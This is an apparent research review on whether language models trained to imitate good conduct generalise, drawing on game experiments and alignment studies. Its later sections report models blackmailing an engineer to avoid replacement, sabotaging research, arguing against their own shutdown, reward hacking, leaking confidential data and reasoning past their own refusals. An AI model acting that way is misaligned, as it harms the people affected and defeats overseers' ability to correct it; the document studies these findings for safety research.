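Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it in a dish. Each soup earns both cooks 20 points, so neither can gain at the other's expense and the game tests only skill.

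The researchers recorded pairs of people playing about 16 games in each of five kitchens. For each kitchen, they trained one clone on half of the games and another on the other half. The first clone was the learner, and the second stood in for an unfamiliar person and was called the "proxy human". Because they had so few recordings, they gave the clones a hand-made summary of the kitchen, such as where the nearest onion was, instead of its full layout.

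The clones sometimes got stuck and kept walking into each other. This looks like learner-caused shift, since a clone that has just blocked its partner is in a position the recordings rarely cover. Carroll and colleagues overrode the cloned policy with a rule that made a clone take a random action if it had not moved for three time steps. In three of the kitchens, most clones paired with a copy of themselves then scored about as well as an average person did. They scored much lower in the other two, where good play involved passing ingredients over a counter.

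With the proxy human as partner, the clone generally did at least as well as agents trained by *self-play*, which learn from rewards by playing with copies of themselves. Self-play agents were excellent partners for each other but had rigid habits. In a ring-shaped kitchen, for example, they usually relied on everyone going round in one particular direction, and kept colliding with a partner who went the other way. The best partner was a third kind of agent, which had learned from rewards while playing with the first clone. Unlike the clone, which only imitated human movement, this agent had practised responding to it.

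Carroll and colleagues then had 60 people play with either a self-play agent or the agent that had practised with the clone. The agent that had practised with the clone scored higher in three of the five kitchens and about the same in the other two. In some cases, it and its human partner outscored pairs of people. But no one in the study played with the clone itself. The clone's only unfamiliar partner was the proxy human, which had learned in the same way from the same group of players and was probably easier to work with than a real stranger. The study therefore shows that a clone can be a useful practice partner, but provides much less evidence about whether the clone itself is a good partner.

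### New kitchens and odd preferences

Each of these clones worked in the kitchen where people had made its recordings. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, tested clones in new kitchens. Their demonstrator was a program designed to play like a person. They recorded one game in each of 40 kitchens and trained clones on half of the data. Pairs of these clones played in five other kitchens, which ranged from easy to hard, and delivered no soup in any of them. They started on the first tasks but eventually got stuck.

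Yang and colleagues trained other clones on the same recordings, but started them from the weights of a self-play agent that had practised in many kitchens. These clones did deliver soups, and scored much closer to the demonstrator. Yet both kinds of clone predicted the demonstrator's recorded actions almost equally well. Like people, who often wait because the game runs so fast, the demonstrator waited in about 55% of time steps. The plain clones predicted its actions well mostly by expecting it to wait even more often.

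Besides facing new kitchens, the plain clones had few recordings to learn from and saw the full layout instead of a hand-made summary. But the successful clones had the same handicaps, so the difference must come from the prior that their earlier practice gave them. Practising for points suits a game in which both players want the same thing. In a social dilemma, it can teach a model to defect, as it did when Tennant and colleagues rewarded a model for its own score.

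A new partner can also have unexpected preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, by Yu, Gao and colleagues, tested this in a kitchen with onions and tomatoes, where mixed soups earned nothing. Onion soup was the quickest way to score, but some people preferred to make tomato soup. Agents trained only with efficient partners often put onions into pots that already contained tomatoes. Yu and colleagues trained another agent with partners that had various hidden preferences. With a partner scripted to use tomatoes, this agent scored about ten times as much as the others. In a study with 60 volunteers, it was the only agent that correctly added tomatoes to a partner's half-filled pot.

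That agent learned from rewards, not from recordings of people. Yu and colleagues found that clones trained on whole human games did not reproduce the range of people's habits, so they also wrote scripted partners. A clone trained on many people's games can play like an average of them, and may then be of little use for testing how a learner copes with an unusual person.

### Copying your own best negotiations

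A learner can also act as its own demonstrator. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) tested this with Deal or No Deal, a game in which two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player knows only how much the items are worth to itself. The players exchange messages, then each privately submits a claim. If the claims are incompatible, both get nothing.

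Two copies of GPT-3.5 played 500 games. Liao and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the dialogues from players who had scored above average, and repeated this for up to ten rounds. Players kept their own points in one version of the game, while both received the total in another. The table gives average scores before training and the best averages afterwards.

| Version | With a copy of itself, before | With a copy of itself, after | With people, before | With people, after |
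|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each player keeps its own points | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Both players receive the total | 0.7 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 11.6 |

The improvement carried over to games with people, although the model had only played itself. In the version where players kept their own points, the share of games with people that ended in agreement rose from 13% to 77%, but the model's scores in the games that reached agreement showed no upward trend. It had mostly learned to follow the rules and to stop inventing items. Its messages also became more accurate, and perhaps more honest. The share that misstated its values, made an impossible proposal or contradicted an earlier agreement fell from 27% to 6%.

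Liao and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 300 games between people, which raised its average score with people from 0.7 to 4.8. This is closer to copying a human role model, and it worked well with human partners the model had never met. But in both versions, reaching a deal was in the model's own interest, so neither tests whether it would give anything up for its partner. In a third version, where one player's gain was the other's loss, the model didn't improve against GPT-4.

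### Copying a formula

Willingness to make a sacrifice is easier to test in a social dilemma. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, fine-tuned two copies of GPT-4o on the choices and written reasoning of two imaginary players. One is purely self-interested, while the other is partly Kantian and also considers how well it would do if everyone acted as it does.

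Let $U(x,y)$ be the points a player can expect if it follows strategy $x$ and its partner follows $y$, and let $\hat y$ be what it expects its partner to do. The self-interested player chooses the $x$ that makes $U(x,\hat y)$ as large as possible. The Kantian player maximises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,U(x,\hat y)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,U(x,x).$$

The demonstrator in this experiment was a formula. Each model learned from 400 examples of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before replying. The payoffs varied between examples. Lu and colleagues then tested the models on this game and on two that were not in the training data. In the Trust Game, one player can invest points, which grow, and the other can return a share or keep everything. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes an equal or unequal split, and both get very little if the other rejects it.

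The table shows how often each player made the more cooperative or accepting choice, averaged over six sets of payoffs per game. The figures for people come from an earlier experiment with 112 participants.

| Choice | People | GPT-4o before training | Self-interested copy | Kantian copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperates as first player | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperates after cooperation | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
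| Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperates after defection | 6% | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| Trust Game: invests | 44% | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Trust Game: returns a share | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Ultimatum Game: proposes an equal split | 51% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Ultimatum Game: accepts an unequal split | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |

GPT-4o already cooperated almost every time before the training, so the Kantian copy's high rates are not evidence that copying a cooperator makes a model cooperative. The self-interested copy is better evidence of what copying does, because its behaviour changed a lot. Training on four hundred examples of selfish play made it stop repaying cooperation in the game it had trained on, and made it return a share much less often in the Trust Game, which none of its examples mentioned.

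Telling GPT-4o to be self-interested, without any training, had not had this effect. It continued to cooperate at high rates.

### Did the copies follow the formula?

A formula is useful as a demonstrator because anyone can work out what it would do in a new situation. The copies often did something different from the formula, even in the game they had trained on.

Given the expectations about partners that Lu and colleagues used in training, a first player following the self-interested formula would defect under five of the six sets of test payoffs, but the copy always cooperated. Lu and colleagues suggest that their choice of examples caused this. They had favoured cases that would distinguish self-interest from other motives, and in many of these, cooperating first was in the player's own interest. The copy seems to have learned to cooperate first without learning the calculation behind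 that choice.

The Kantian formula doesn't always favour cooperation either. Under one set of payoffs, mutual cooperation earns each player 45 points, while betraying a cooperator earns 90 and leaves the victim with 10. If everyone cooperated as first player and betrayed as second, each player would average 50 points over the two roles, so the formula prescribes betrayal. The copy partly followed the formula, repaying cooperation only 32% of the time. Under another set, where mutual cooperation earns 55 points, the formula still narrowly prescribes betrayal, but the copy cooperated every time.

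The copies deviated further from their formulas in the Ultimatum Game. A self-interested player accepts any offer that beats rejection, but the self-interested copy always rejected the unequal split when accepting gave it 15 points and rejecting gave it 10. Lu and colleagues explain that a Kantian player would propose unequal splits and accept any offer. The Kantian copy instead always proposed equal splits and rejected about half of the unequal ones, which many people would call fair.

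### From games to cars and prices

Lu and colleagues also asked the models about self-driving cars that must sacrifice either their passengers or a larger number of pedestrians. In one set of questions, 20 pedestrians were in danger, and the model had to imagine itself in the car with a coworker or a family member. The table shows how willing each model was to buy two kinds of car, on a scale from 0 to 100.

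| Type of car and companion | People | GPT-4o before training | Self-interested copy | Kantian copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saves the most lives, coworker aboard | 37 | 71 | 88 | 67 |
| Saves the most lives, family member aboard | 27 | 66 | 20 | 66 |
| Protects its passengers, coworker aboard | 41 | 21 | 1 | 2 |
| Protects its passengers, family member aboard | 46 | 14 | 0 | 7 |

Lu and colleagues interpret the self-interested copy's drop from 88 to 20 as a response to higher personal stakes. But the scenario put the copy in the car too, and a self-interested passenger would want the car that protects its passengers. The copy expressed almost no interest in that car, whoever was riding with it. The reported average of 20 and its spread are possible only if the copy answered 100 in 40 of the 200 sessions and 0 in the other 160. The Kantian copy's answers about the life-saving car were close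 to those of the original GPT-4o, so the training may have had little effect on them.

The last test was a market with two competing sellers. Each unit cost 1 to make. In a single round, sellers who pursued only their own profits would charge 1.47, while a monopolist controlling both would charge 1.93. Lu and colleagues ran three 300-round simulations for each pairing of models under each of two sets of instructions. When the instructions stressed long-term profit, the original GPT-4o charged the most and two Kantian copies the least, although all the models charged more than 1.47. When the instructions encouraged undercutting, the self-interested copies charged about 1.47 on average and the Kantian copies often charged less.

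The players in this game are the two sellers, so cooperation means keeping prices high, even though low prices are good for customers. The Kantian formula takes into account what a seller would earn if both sellers charged the same price, which raises the price towards the monopoly level. In a single round, two sellers who followed it and expected each other to do so would charge about 1.71. The copies that charged less than 1.47 had moved in the opposite direction. Perhaps they had learned to be "moral" and drew on GPT-4o's existing idea of a moral seller, who doesn't overcharge.

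Training on one game therefore affected behaviour in quite different situations, but the effects often did not match the formula. If the demonstrator had been a person, no one could have calculated the right answers, and people might have mistaken a plausible, decent-looking copy for an accurate one.

### Rewards for good conduct

Rewards can teach a cooperative rule without any demonstrator. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant and colleagues trained Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion parameters, on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with several kinds of reward. One version lost 3 points whenever it defected against a partner who had just cooperated, and its score in the game didn't count towards its reward. Another was rewarded with the total of both players' points.

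They then tested the models on four other two-player games, with new names for the moves and partners who played at random. The model with the penalty almost never defected against a partner who had just cooperated and usually defected after a defection, so its rule had carried over. The model trained on total points cooperated nearly all the time, even in a game where the highest total required some defection. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating also maximises the total, and the model had apparently learned the simpler rule of cooperating.

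The new games had much the same format as the old one, and *MoralReason* (2025) argues that this makes it hard to prove that the models had learned something general. Tennant and colleagues' own checks support this concern. When the researchers kept the original names for the moves but swapped their meanings, the models' behaviour changed. The models also tended to pick the same named moves in prompts that contained no payoffs, so they had partly learned to produce particular words.

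*Pedagogical Games*, a 2026 study, tests transfer to much less similar situations. Its training games consisted of numbers and contained no moral language. Training a language model on these games with moral rewards reduced its harmful actions by up to 35% in interactive environments with unrelated content. This happened only when the model trained on repeated public goods games whose complexity suited its ability. Training on two-player reciprocity games did not have this effect.

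This is evidence against using the Prisoner's Dilemma to teach general kindness. One possible explanation is that a player in a two-player game can learn to treat its partner as the partner treated it, a rule with no obvious application when there is no partner. A contribution to a shared pool benefits everyone, including those who gave nothing, so contributing may be closer to avoiding harm in general. The 35% reduction is also the largest the study found, not the average.

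None of these studies directly compares copying with rewards. Lu and colleagues used GPT-4o, Tennant and colleagues used a far smaller model, and the two groups tested their models on different games, so their results don't show which method makes cooperation carry over better.

### The model you start with

Language models differ widely in how much they cooperate without a demonstrator to copy. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows how often four of the models cooperated overall, after a partner cooperated, and after a partner defected.

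| Model | Overall | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

A model's family did not reliably predict how often its next generation would cooperate. Among Google's models, cooperation rose from 8.3% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% with Gemini 3 Flash. Among OpenAI's smaller models, it fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, while the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. A designer who fine-tuned two of these models on the same recordings could easily end up with one cooperative player and one selfish one, and might wrongly attribute the difference to the recordings when it existed before fine-tuning.

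The overall rates also depend on the partners. Affonso had 16 mostly cheaper models play both each other and fixed strategies, but nine leading models played only fixed strategies, some of which always defected. A model that cooperates only with cooperators will have a lower overall rate the more defectors it meets. The leading models also played each combination of game and strategy only once, so small differences between them mean little.

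Models with similar overall cooperation rates can follow different rules. Most of the games lasted ten rounds, and the players knew which round was the last. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the final round, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round 9 and never in round 10, so someone who watched only the first nine rounds might have expected both models to keep cooperating.

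*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found less cooperation than Affonso did. The six recent models it tested consistently defected in single-round social dilemmas, whether or not they reasoned first. Repeating the game encouraged cooperation when the partner stayed the same, but had a much weaker effect when partners kept changing. Tewolde and colleagues gave the models selfish goals, which may explain part of the difference from Affonso's results. The finding still matters for copying, because a model that has learned to cooperate only with a partner it will meet again may treat strangers very differently.

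Contracts that let players pay each other for cooperating worked better than repetition, as did mediators that players could trust to choose for them. Both can produce cooperation among selfish players, so a designer may not have to rely on a learner's character alone. They are harder to set up for everyday kindness, such as comforting a friend, because people don't usually arrange it by contract.

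### After the learner's own betrayal

Few of these experiments have a learner copy a cooperative person. Carroll and colleagues' clones and Liao and colleagues' model with 300 human games come closest, but in both cases helping the partner also helped the learner. Lu and colleagues tested sacrifice, but their learner copied a formula instead of a person. The adapter that made Mistral-7B cooperate in three new games was trained on another model's reasoning.

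Experiments even more rarely measure what a learner does after its own unprovoked defection. Affonso's rate of cooperation after a partner's defection comes close, but it combines cases where the partner betrayed the model with cases where the partner may have been punishing the model for an earlier betrayal. A contrite player would retaliate only against betrayal, so a rate of 4.5% could come from a model that never cooperates after being punished, or from one that always does but is rarely punished.

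Tennant and colleagues' penalty has a similar gap. It discourages defection against a partner who has just cooperated, but a partner punishes the model by defecting, so the model can retaliate without penalty. Two players who retaliate this way could fall into the same long feud as two tit-for-tat players.

Affonso has published the complete game histories, so researchers should be able to separate the two situations without running new games. To test a copied cooperator, a researcher could insert a single defection by the learner into an otherwise cooperative match, have the partner punish it once, and look at the learner's two moves after the defection. Both moves are needed because contrite and tit-for-tat learners differ only in the second.

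## Do language models trained on examples of good conduct behave well beyond them?

Chatbot developers train their models on far more examples of good conduct than any of these game experiments used, and test them with temptations closer to real work. In one version of the company-email honeypot, the emails also reveal that the engineer responsible for replacing the AI agent is having an affair. When Anthropic ran scenarios like this, models from across the industry, including its own Claude 4, sometimes resorted to blackmail. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company looked for training that would stop this behaviour.

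### Ten thousand refusals

Kutasov and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of showing the model how to behave in such scenarios. They had Claude write tens of thousands of situations in which an AI system has a strong goal and an unethical way of achieving it, such as sabotaging a rival system's work. They collected responses, used a language model to discard those in which the assistant gave in, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the rest. They then tested it on three honeypot evaluations, which covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. Average misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%, even though every training example showed an assistant resisting a very similar temptation.

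The researchers then changed how the assistant wrote its responses by giving it extra instructions, such as to think carefully about its role and to oppose deception. They deleted these instructions before training. The assistant still resisted every temptation, but it now discussed why giving in would be wrong more often, whereas before it had often ignored the opportunity. With the best set of instructions, misconduct after training fell to about 3%.

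In a third set of examples, a user faces a dilemma and asks for advice, while the assistant itself faces no temptation. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automatic defences do more without human approval, because attacks now move faster than staff can respond. The assistant gives careful advice in line with Claude's *constitution*, the document that describes how Anthropic wants its models to think and behave.

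| Examples added to Claude Sonnet 4's training | Size in tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, in which the assistant resists | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies in which it also voices ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice resembles the test much less than the near-copies do, because the assistant only talks and someone else makes the decision. Yet training on 3 million tokens of advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of near-copies. The model trained on advice also scored best overall at avoiding misaligned behaviour in a broader automated assessment.

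Training on near-copies of a test can also hide a problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on them, almost never blackmailed anyone in the honeypot test. But in situations far from its training examples, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on near-copies. A developer who saw only the honeypot scores would have thought the two models were about equally safe.

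The demonstrator in these experiments was Claude, writing under better conditions than it would have when deployed. For the advice examples, it drafted each reply with guidance from the constitution, then rewrote it to fit the relevant section more closely. Without this rewrite, misconduct was 19%, hardly better than with no added training, so switching from temptations to advice can't explain the improvement by itself. A considerate person's first reply may likewise be a much worse example than one they write after thinking it over.

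*SIGMA* (2026) reports a similar transfer, from single exchanges about dilemmas to agents that work over several turns. Supervised fine-tuning cut the average rate of agentic misalignment from 79.1% to 3.8%, and reinforcement learning cut it to 9.0%. An existing set of carefully chosen safety examples left it at 27.2%.

### What a model falls back on

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for Claude 4's misconduct. Its training in good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded blackmail, its training in other skills might have had a bad side effect, or its safety training might not have covered the kind of situation in which it misbehaved. They now think this gap in safety training is largely responsible. Nearly all the safety examples were ordinary chats, in which the assistant had no tools for sending email or running programs.

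In their account, when a model's safety examples give it no guidance, it falls back on patterns learned from its pretraining text. An email agent discovering a plan to replace it could be the opening of a thriller, and science fiction contains many AI systems that turn against people.

Changing the AI system's name provided some evidence for this account. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI system in the story had a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude". Some of its good conduct seems to have depended on the character it had learned to play. This matters because companies often give chatbots custom names. But the model still misbehaved frequently under the name Claude, so the name explains only part of the problem.

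The researchers also tried to change the expectations directly. They trained a base model, which had only been pretrained, on 14 million tokens of fiction about AI systems that follow the constitution, and then on ordinary chats. This reduced misconduct significantly, although the stories were not written to cover blackmail or the other temptations in the test. In later experiments, they added about 12,000 stories that narrated a character's thoughts as it set boundaries, handled self-criticism or stayed calm in a hard conversation. Misconduct then fell by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

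Training on a large collection of stories and documents about the constitution, such as invented blog posts and podcast transcripts, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The models in this comparison had received much less safety training than Claude Sonnet 4, which may explain why the initial rate was so high. Even after such training, a model could give different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what it thinks itself.

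The success of the stories shows that a model can learn to behave better from text that contains no examples of its own replies. It doesn't prove that science fiction caused the misconduct, because good stories might help whatever the cause.

Small changes to the setting also helped. In a reinforcement learning experiment, the model practised responding to harmful requests in a chat. Kutasov and colleagues kept the requests but added tool descriptions and made the developer's instructions more varied. Although the tools were never useful for the task, the model's honeypot scores improved faster, by a small but significant amount. They changed the tools and instructions together, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

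To test whether the benefits last, the researchers used reinforcement learning to further train several versions of a smaller model to avoid harm. The versions previously trained on text about the constitution kept their advantage. The version without that earlier training also improved, which is evidence against the idea that this kind of reinforcement learning had been encouraging misconduct. But this was an easy test of whether the benefits last, because the additional training also rewarded good conduct.

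Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning *reward hacking* (getting a high score without doing what the designer wanted) if its training encourages it. They also acknowledge that Opus 4.5's score of 0% on these honeypots covers only the scenarios they tested. Most of their experiments used small and medium-sized Claude models, and other developers' models may respond differently.

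### Reasons, or any extra sentence?

The examples that worked best for Claude differed from the others in their reasons, but they also came from different instructions or an extra round of editing. None of the comparisons replaced the ethical reasoning with irrelevant text. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) ran such a comparison with a much simpler habit in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*.

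They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on solved mathematics problems that always had the final answer in a box. They wanted it to box its answers to all questions, including requests for gift ideas and technical instructions. In some versions, they put the same sentence before every training answer.

| Sentence added to each training answer | Boxed answers to non-mathematical questions |
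|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| A statement that the model always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |
| The same statement, with no training on the boxed answer itself | 97.4% |
| "This is one question from a larger set of problems." | 62.5% |
| Other irrelevant sentences | 21.5% to 44.5% |

The model learned from the examples alone to box its answers in mathematics. Once it had learned to say that it always boxes answers, it boxed them almost everywhere. De la Fuente and Conmy think this happens because a model that has just written that it boxes its answers tends to continue consistently. This tendency can therefore make a model follow a principle it has just stated, just as it makes a model with many wrong sums in its history produce more of them.

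The irrelevant sentence's effect is harder to explain, and de la Fuente and Conmy don't try to. It produced 62% of the improvement that the stated reason did, and the least effective irrelevant sentence produced 13%. Perhaps the model learned to open every answer with the same words, which then made it more likely to produce what had followed them in training. The stated reason still did much better than any irrelevant sentence, so its content mattered. But a researcher who compared only the first two rows of the table would have credited the reason with the whole improvement.

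Announcing a habit is also a poor substitute for explaining why blackmail is wrong, so De la Fuente and Conmy tried two richer traits with another small model, Qwen3.5-4B. One was concern about animal welfare. They compared training on advice justified by animal suffering with training on similar advice justified by ordinary practical reasons. The model trained on the first kind showed more concern for animals in its answers to 200 new prompts, and still answered coding questions normally.

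The other trait was self-preservation. The training examples contained arguments for keeping the AI system running, and the model trained on the most explicit first-person reasons argued hardest against its own replacement in 36 simulated conversations. Explicit reasons seem to help a trait carry over, whether the trait is good or bad.

### When good conduct washes out

A company may adapt a model to new tasks long after teaching it to behave well. De la Fuente and Conmy tested how such later training affects two versions of Qwen3-32B from the Model Spec Midtraining project. One had been trained only on examples of good conduct, and the other had first been trained on documents explaining the principles behind those examples. They then trained both versions on generic questions paired with the model's own answers.

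Misconduct rose in both models, although nothing in this additional training encouraged it. At its worst point, the model trained only on examples had lost 88% of its improvement over the original Qwen model, while the one that had read the documents had lost 39%. The researchers ran this comparison only once, so the exact difference is uncertain.

The order of training made a large difference in another experiment. When the ordinary examples were mixed with the examples of good conduct from the start, misconduct stayed at about 4%. In a separate run, the ordinary examples came afterwards, and misconduct returned to 41%, about the same as in the original model. A developer who tests a model's character should therefore test it again after every later round of training, even one that seems harmless.

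### Does copying only memorise?

Many researchers would have expected the 10,000 refusals to do little. In 2025, Chu and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) and summed up the results as "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes". *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) supports this view with evidence from inside the models. It reports that SFT quickly adds highly specialised features, while RL largely preserves the base model's representations.

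In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the failure of copying and looked for its cause. One of their tasks was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The training examples called the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". The test instructions renamed them, for example to 1 for up and 2 for down. A Qwen model that had solved 98% of the original puzzles solved none under the new names.

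The model could still solve 93% of the puzzles when Lin and colleagues gave it the new instructions but secretly accepted the old words. Because the instructions never changed in training, it had learned to ignore them. Lin and colleagues then trained models on examples with many different names for the moves, with written reasoning, or with both. The table gives the Qwen model's success rates. The last two columns are averages over three sets of new names and three harder kinds of puzzle.

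| Training | Original puzzles | Renamed moves | Harder puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves only | 98% | 0% | 39% |
| Moves only, varied names | 91% | 88% | 32% |
| Written reasoning | 100% | 58% | 46% |
| Written reasoning, varied names | 100% | 98% | 57% |
| Reinforcement learning after brief fine-tuning | 90% | 67% | 27% |

Varying the names solved one problem, and written reasoning helped with the other. Using both beat reinforcement learning on every version of the puzzle. Chatbot training can have the same weakness if every example of kindness begins with similar instructions to a similar assistant. The model may then learn to be kind without learning to take into account whom it is dealing with.

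The length of training also affects the comparison. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained models on mathematics problems with long written solutions. Performance on other subjects often fell at first, then rose above its starting level. A researcher who stopped early would have concluded that copying does not generalise. On graduate-level science questions, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model scored 44.1% before training. One pass through 20,000 examples raised this to 46.8%, while eight passes through 2,500 examples, the same number of training steps, raised it to 59.9%. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained little or got worse.

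Earlier comparisons may also have given the copying model too few examples. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that reinforcement learning typically trains on several attempts at each question, eight in their experiment, while the copying model trains on one correct answer. When they gave both the same number of attempts, about 138,000, copying generalised from mathematics to other reasoning tasks about as well as reinforcement learning. With a suitable mixture of demonstrators, it did better. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) also suggests that poor generalisation may come from unfavourable training conditions rather than an inherent limit.

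However, both results relied on earlier reinforcement learning. In Hou and colleagues' best mixture, a model that had learned from rewards produced 90% of the examples, and such a model also produced the written reasoning in Lin and colleagues' examples. These results show that copying can pass on what another system learned from rewards, but not that copying could replace that learning.

A human role model may also be a less convenient demonstrator, because a kind person's writing may differ from the learner's even more than another model's does. Hou and colleagues found that examples from a model close to the learner worked better than examples from a stronger but less similar one. De la Fuente and Conmy found that reasons written by a different model produced stronger traits but did more damage to the learner's performance on science questions.

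Most of this dispute concerns puzzles and mathematics, but a model's skills can generalise while its conduct gets worse. Ren and colleagues' models became better at reasoning and also more likely to answer harmful requests. After training on long mathematical reasoning, a model would often begin with a warning, reason that the answer was for educational purposes, and then provide the harmful details. The researchers found such excuses in 67.3% of responses to harmful requests, compared with 31.0% after training on the same problems without the long reasoning and 6.3% before training. They suggest that the model had learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles, including its own tendency to refuse.

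### Narrow lessons that spread

*Emergent misalignment* is broad misconduct that develops after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. In a 2025 study, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, and the models began to misbehave in ways unrelated to programming. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in an OpenAI model fine-tuned to give bad medical advice. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's scores on two medical tests fell by 0.35 and 0.30, while its score on general questions about alignment fell more, by 0.46.

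So copying a few bad examples can change a model's behaviour very widely, whereas 10,000 refusals hardly changed Claude's behaviour in nearly identical situations. This may be because the bad examples reveal more about the demonstrator. Many kinds of assistant would decline to sabotage a rival, including one that was just busy with its task, but few would deliberately give a patient dangerous advice. Refusals that include moral reasoning rule out more kinds of assistant, which would fit their stronger effect.

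Removing bad actions from a set of examples may not remove their influence. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), models trained on synthetic records of an assistant using tools leaked confidential information more often in honeypot tests, and filtering out the harmful actions did not meaningfully reduce the misconduct. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that documents about good behaviour do not protect a model against the emergent misalignment that can follow reward hacking.

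Training a model on one good trait can also change others in ways the trait's name doesn't suggest. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, cite a study in which models trained to be more empathetic became more likely to promote conspiracy theories or give problematic advice. In their own experiments, they trained four base models on one value at a time and measured the effect on 66 values. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the model's internal activity when it applied the two values was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.45.

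Jagadeesh and colleagues tried to make good behaviour spread by rewarding it. They wrote criteria for 15 traits, such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction, and generated difficult conversations about health, law, business and other subjects. They used these conversations for 5% of one model's reinforcement learning and compared that model with another that had the same amount of ordinary training. The model trained on the conversations did better on 44 of 53 tests from outside the training data and significantly worse on three. Its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher.

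In a stricter experiment, the 5% consisted only of conversations about health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. For example, its score for avoiding reward hacking on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. When the researchers used the multi-subject conversations again but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the 15 traits, they found no significant improvement. The improvement therefore came from rewarding the traits, since discussing difficult subjects was not enough.

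Part of the change was greater caution. Refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. But the model did better on 19 of 20 tests even when the researchers counted only questions that both models answered. It also did better on 14 of 16 tests based on real user data, which makes it less likely that the model had merely learned to recognise artificial tests.

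The model was also less affected by later training on bad medical advice. Its score on general alignment questions fell by 0.07, compared with 0.46 for a model that had received no reinforcement learning, so the protection may have come from reinforcement learning in general. Jagadeesh and colleagues also didn't train a model to copy good answers to the same conversations, so their study cannot show whether rewarding good traits works better than demonstrating them. *SIGMA* found a small advantage for copying on agentic misalignment.

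### New situations or compounding errors?

Most of the failures in these experiments come from world-caused shift. The researchers, not Claude's own mistakes, moved it from a chat to an office with access to email, and a perfect demonstrator in its place would have read the same messages about its own replacement. The renamed moves in Sokoban and the new names for Claude are also changes in the world.

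When a model loses its good conduct after later training, the problem is separate from both kinds of distribution shift, because the policy can change while the situations stay the same.

Errors could still compound within a single test as the model builds on its own words. Kutasov and colleagues quote a model that first calls the use of private information an ethical grey area, then argues that being shut down would stop it from serving its goal. A good demonstrator would probably not have begun this line of reasoning, and each excuse may make the next step easier. The models that reasoned their way into answering harmful requests may have gone wrong in the same way. In the harder Sokoban puzzles, an early mistake can be permanent because the player can push a box but not pull it.

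To separate the two causes, a researcher could stop a bad run just before the first excuse and let the demonstrator continue, then do the same just after it. If the demonstrator behaves well from both points, the situation was manageable and the learner's own words caused the misconduct. The researcher could also make the task longer and see whether misconduct grows faster than the number of temptations.

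Most honeypot tests are too short to show whether errors compound, but other researchers have measured drift in long conversations, which is a reason to expect some compounding. A test of contrition would start after the model has sent a threatening email and record whether its next message is an apology or another threat.

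## Would copying a good person make a powerful AI safe?

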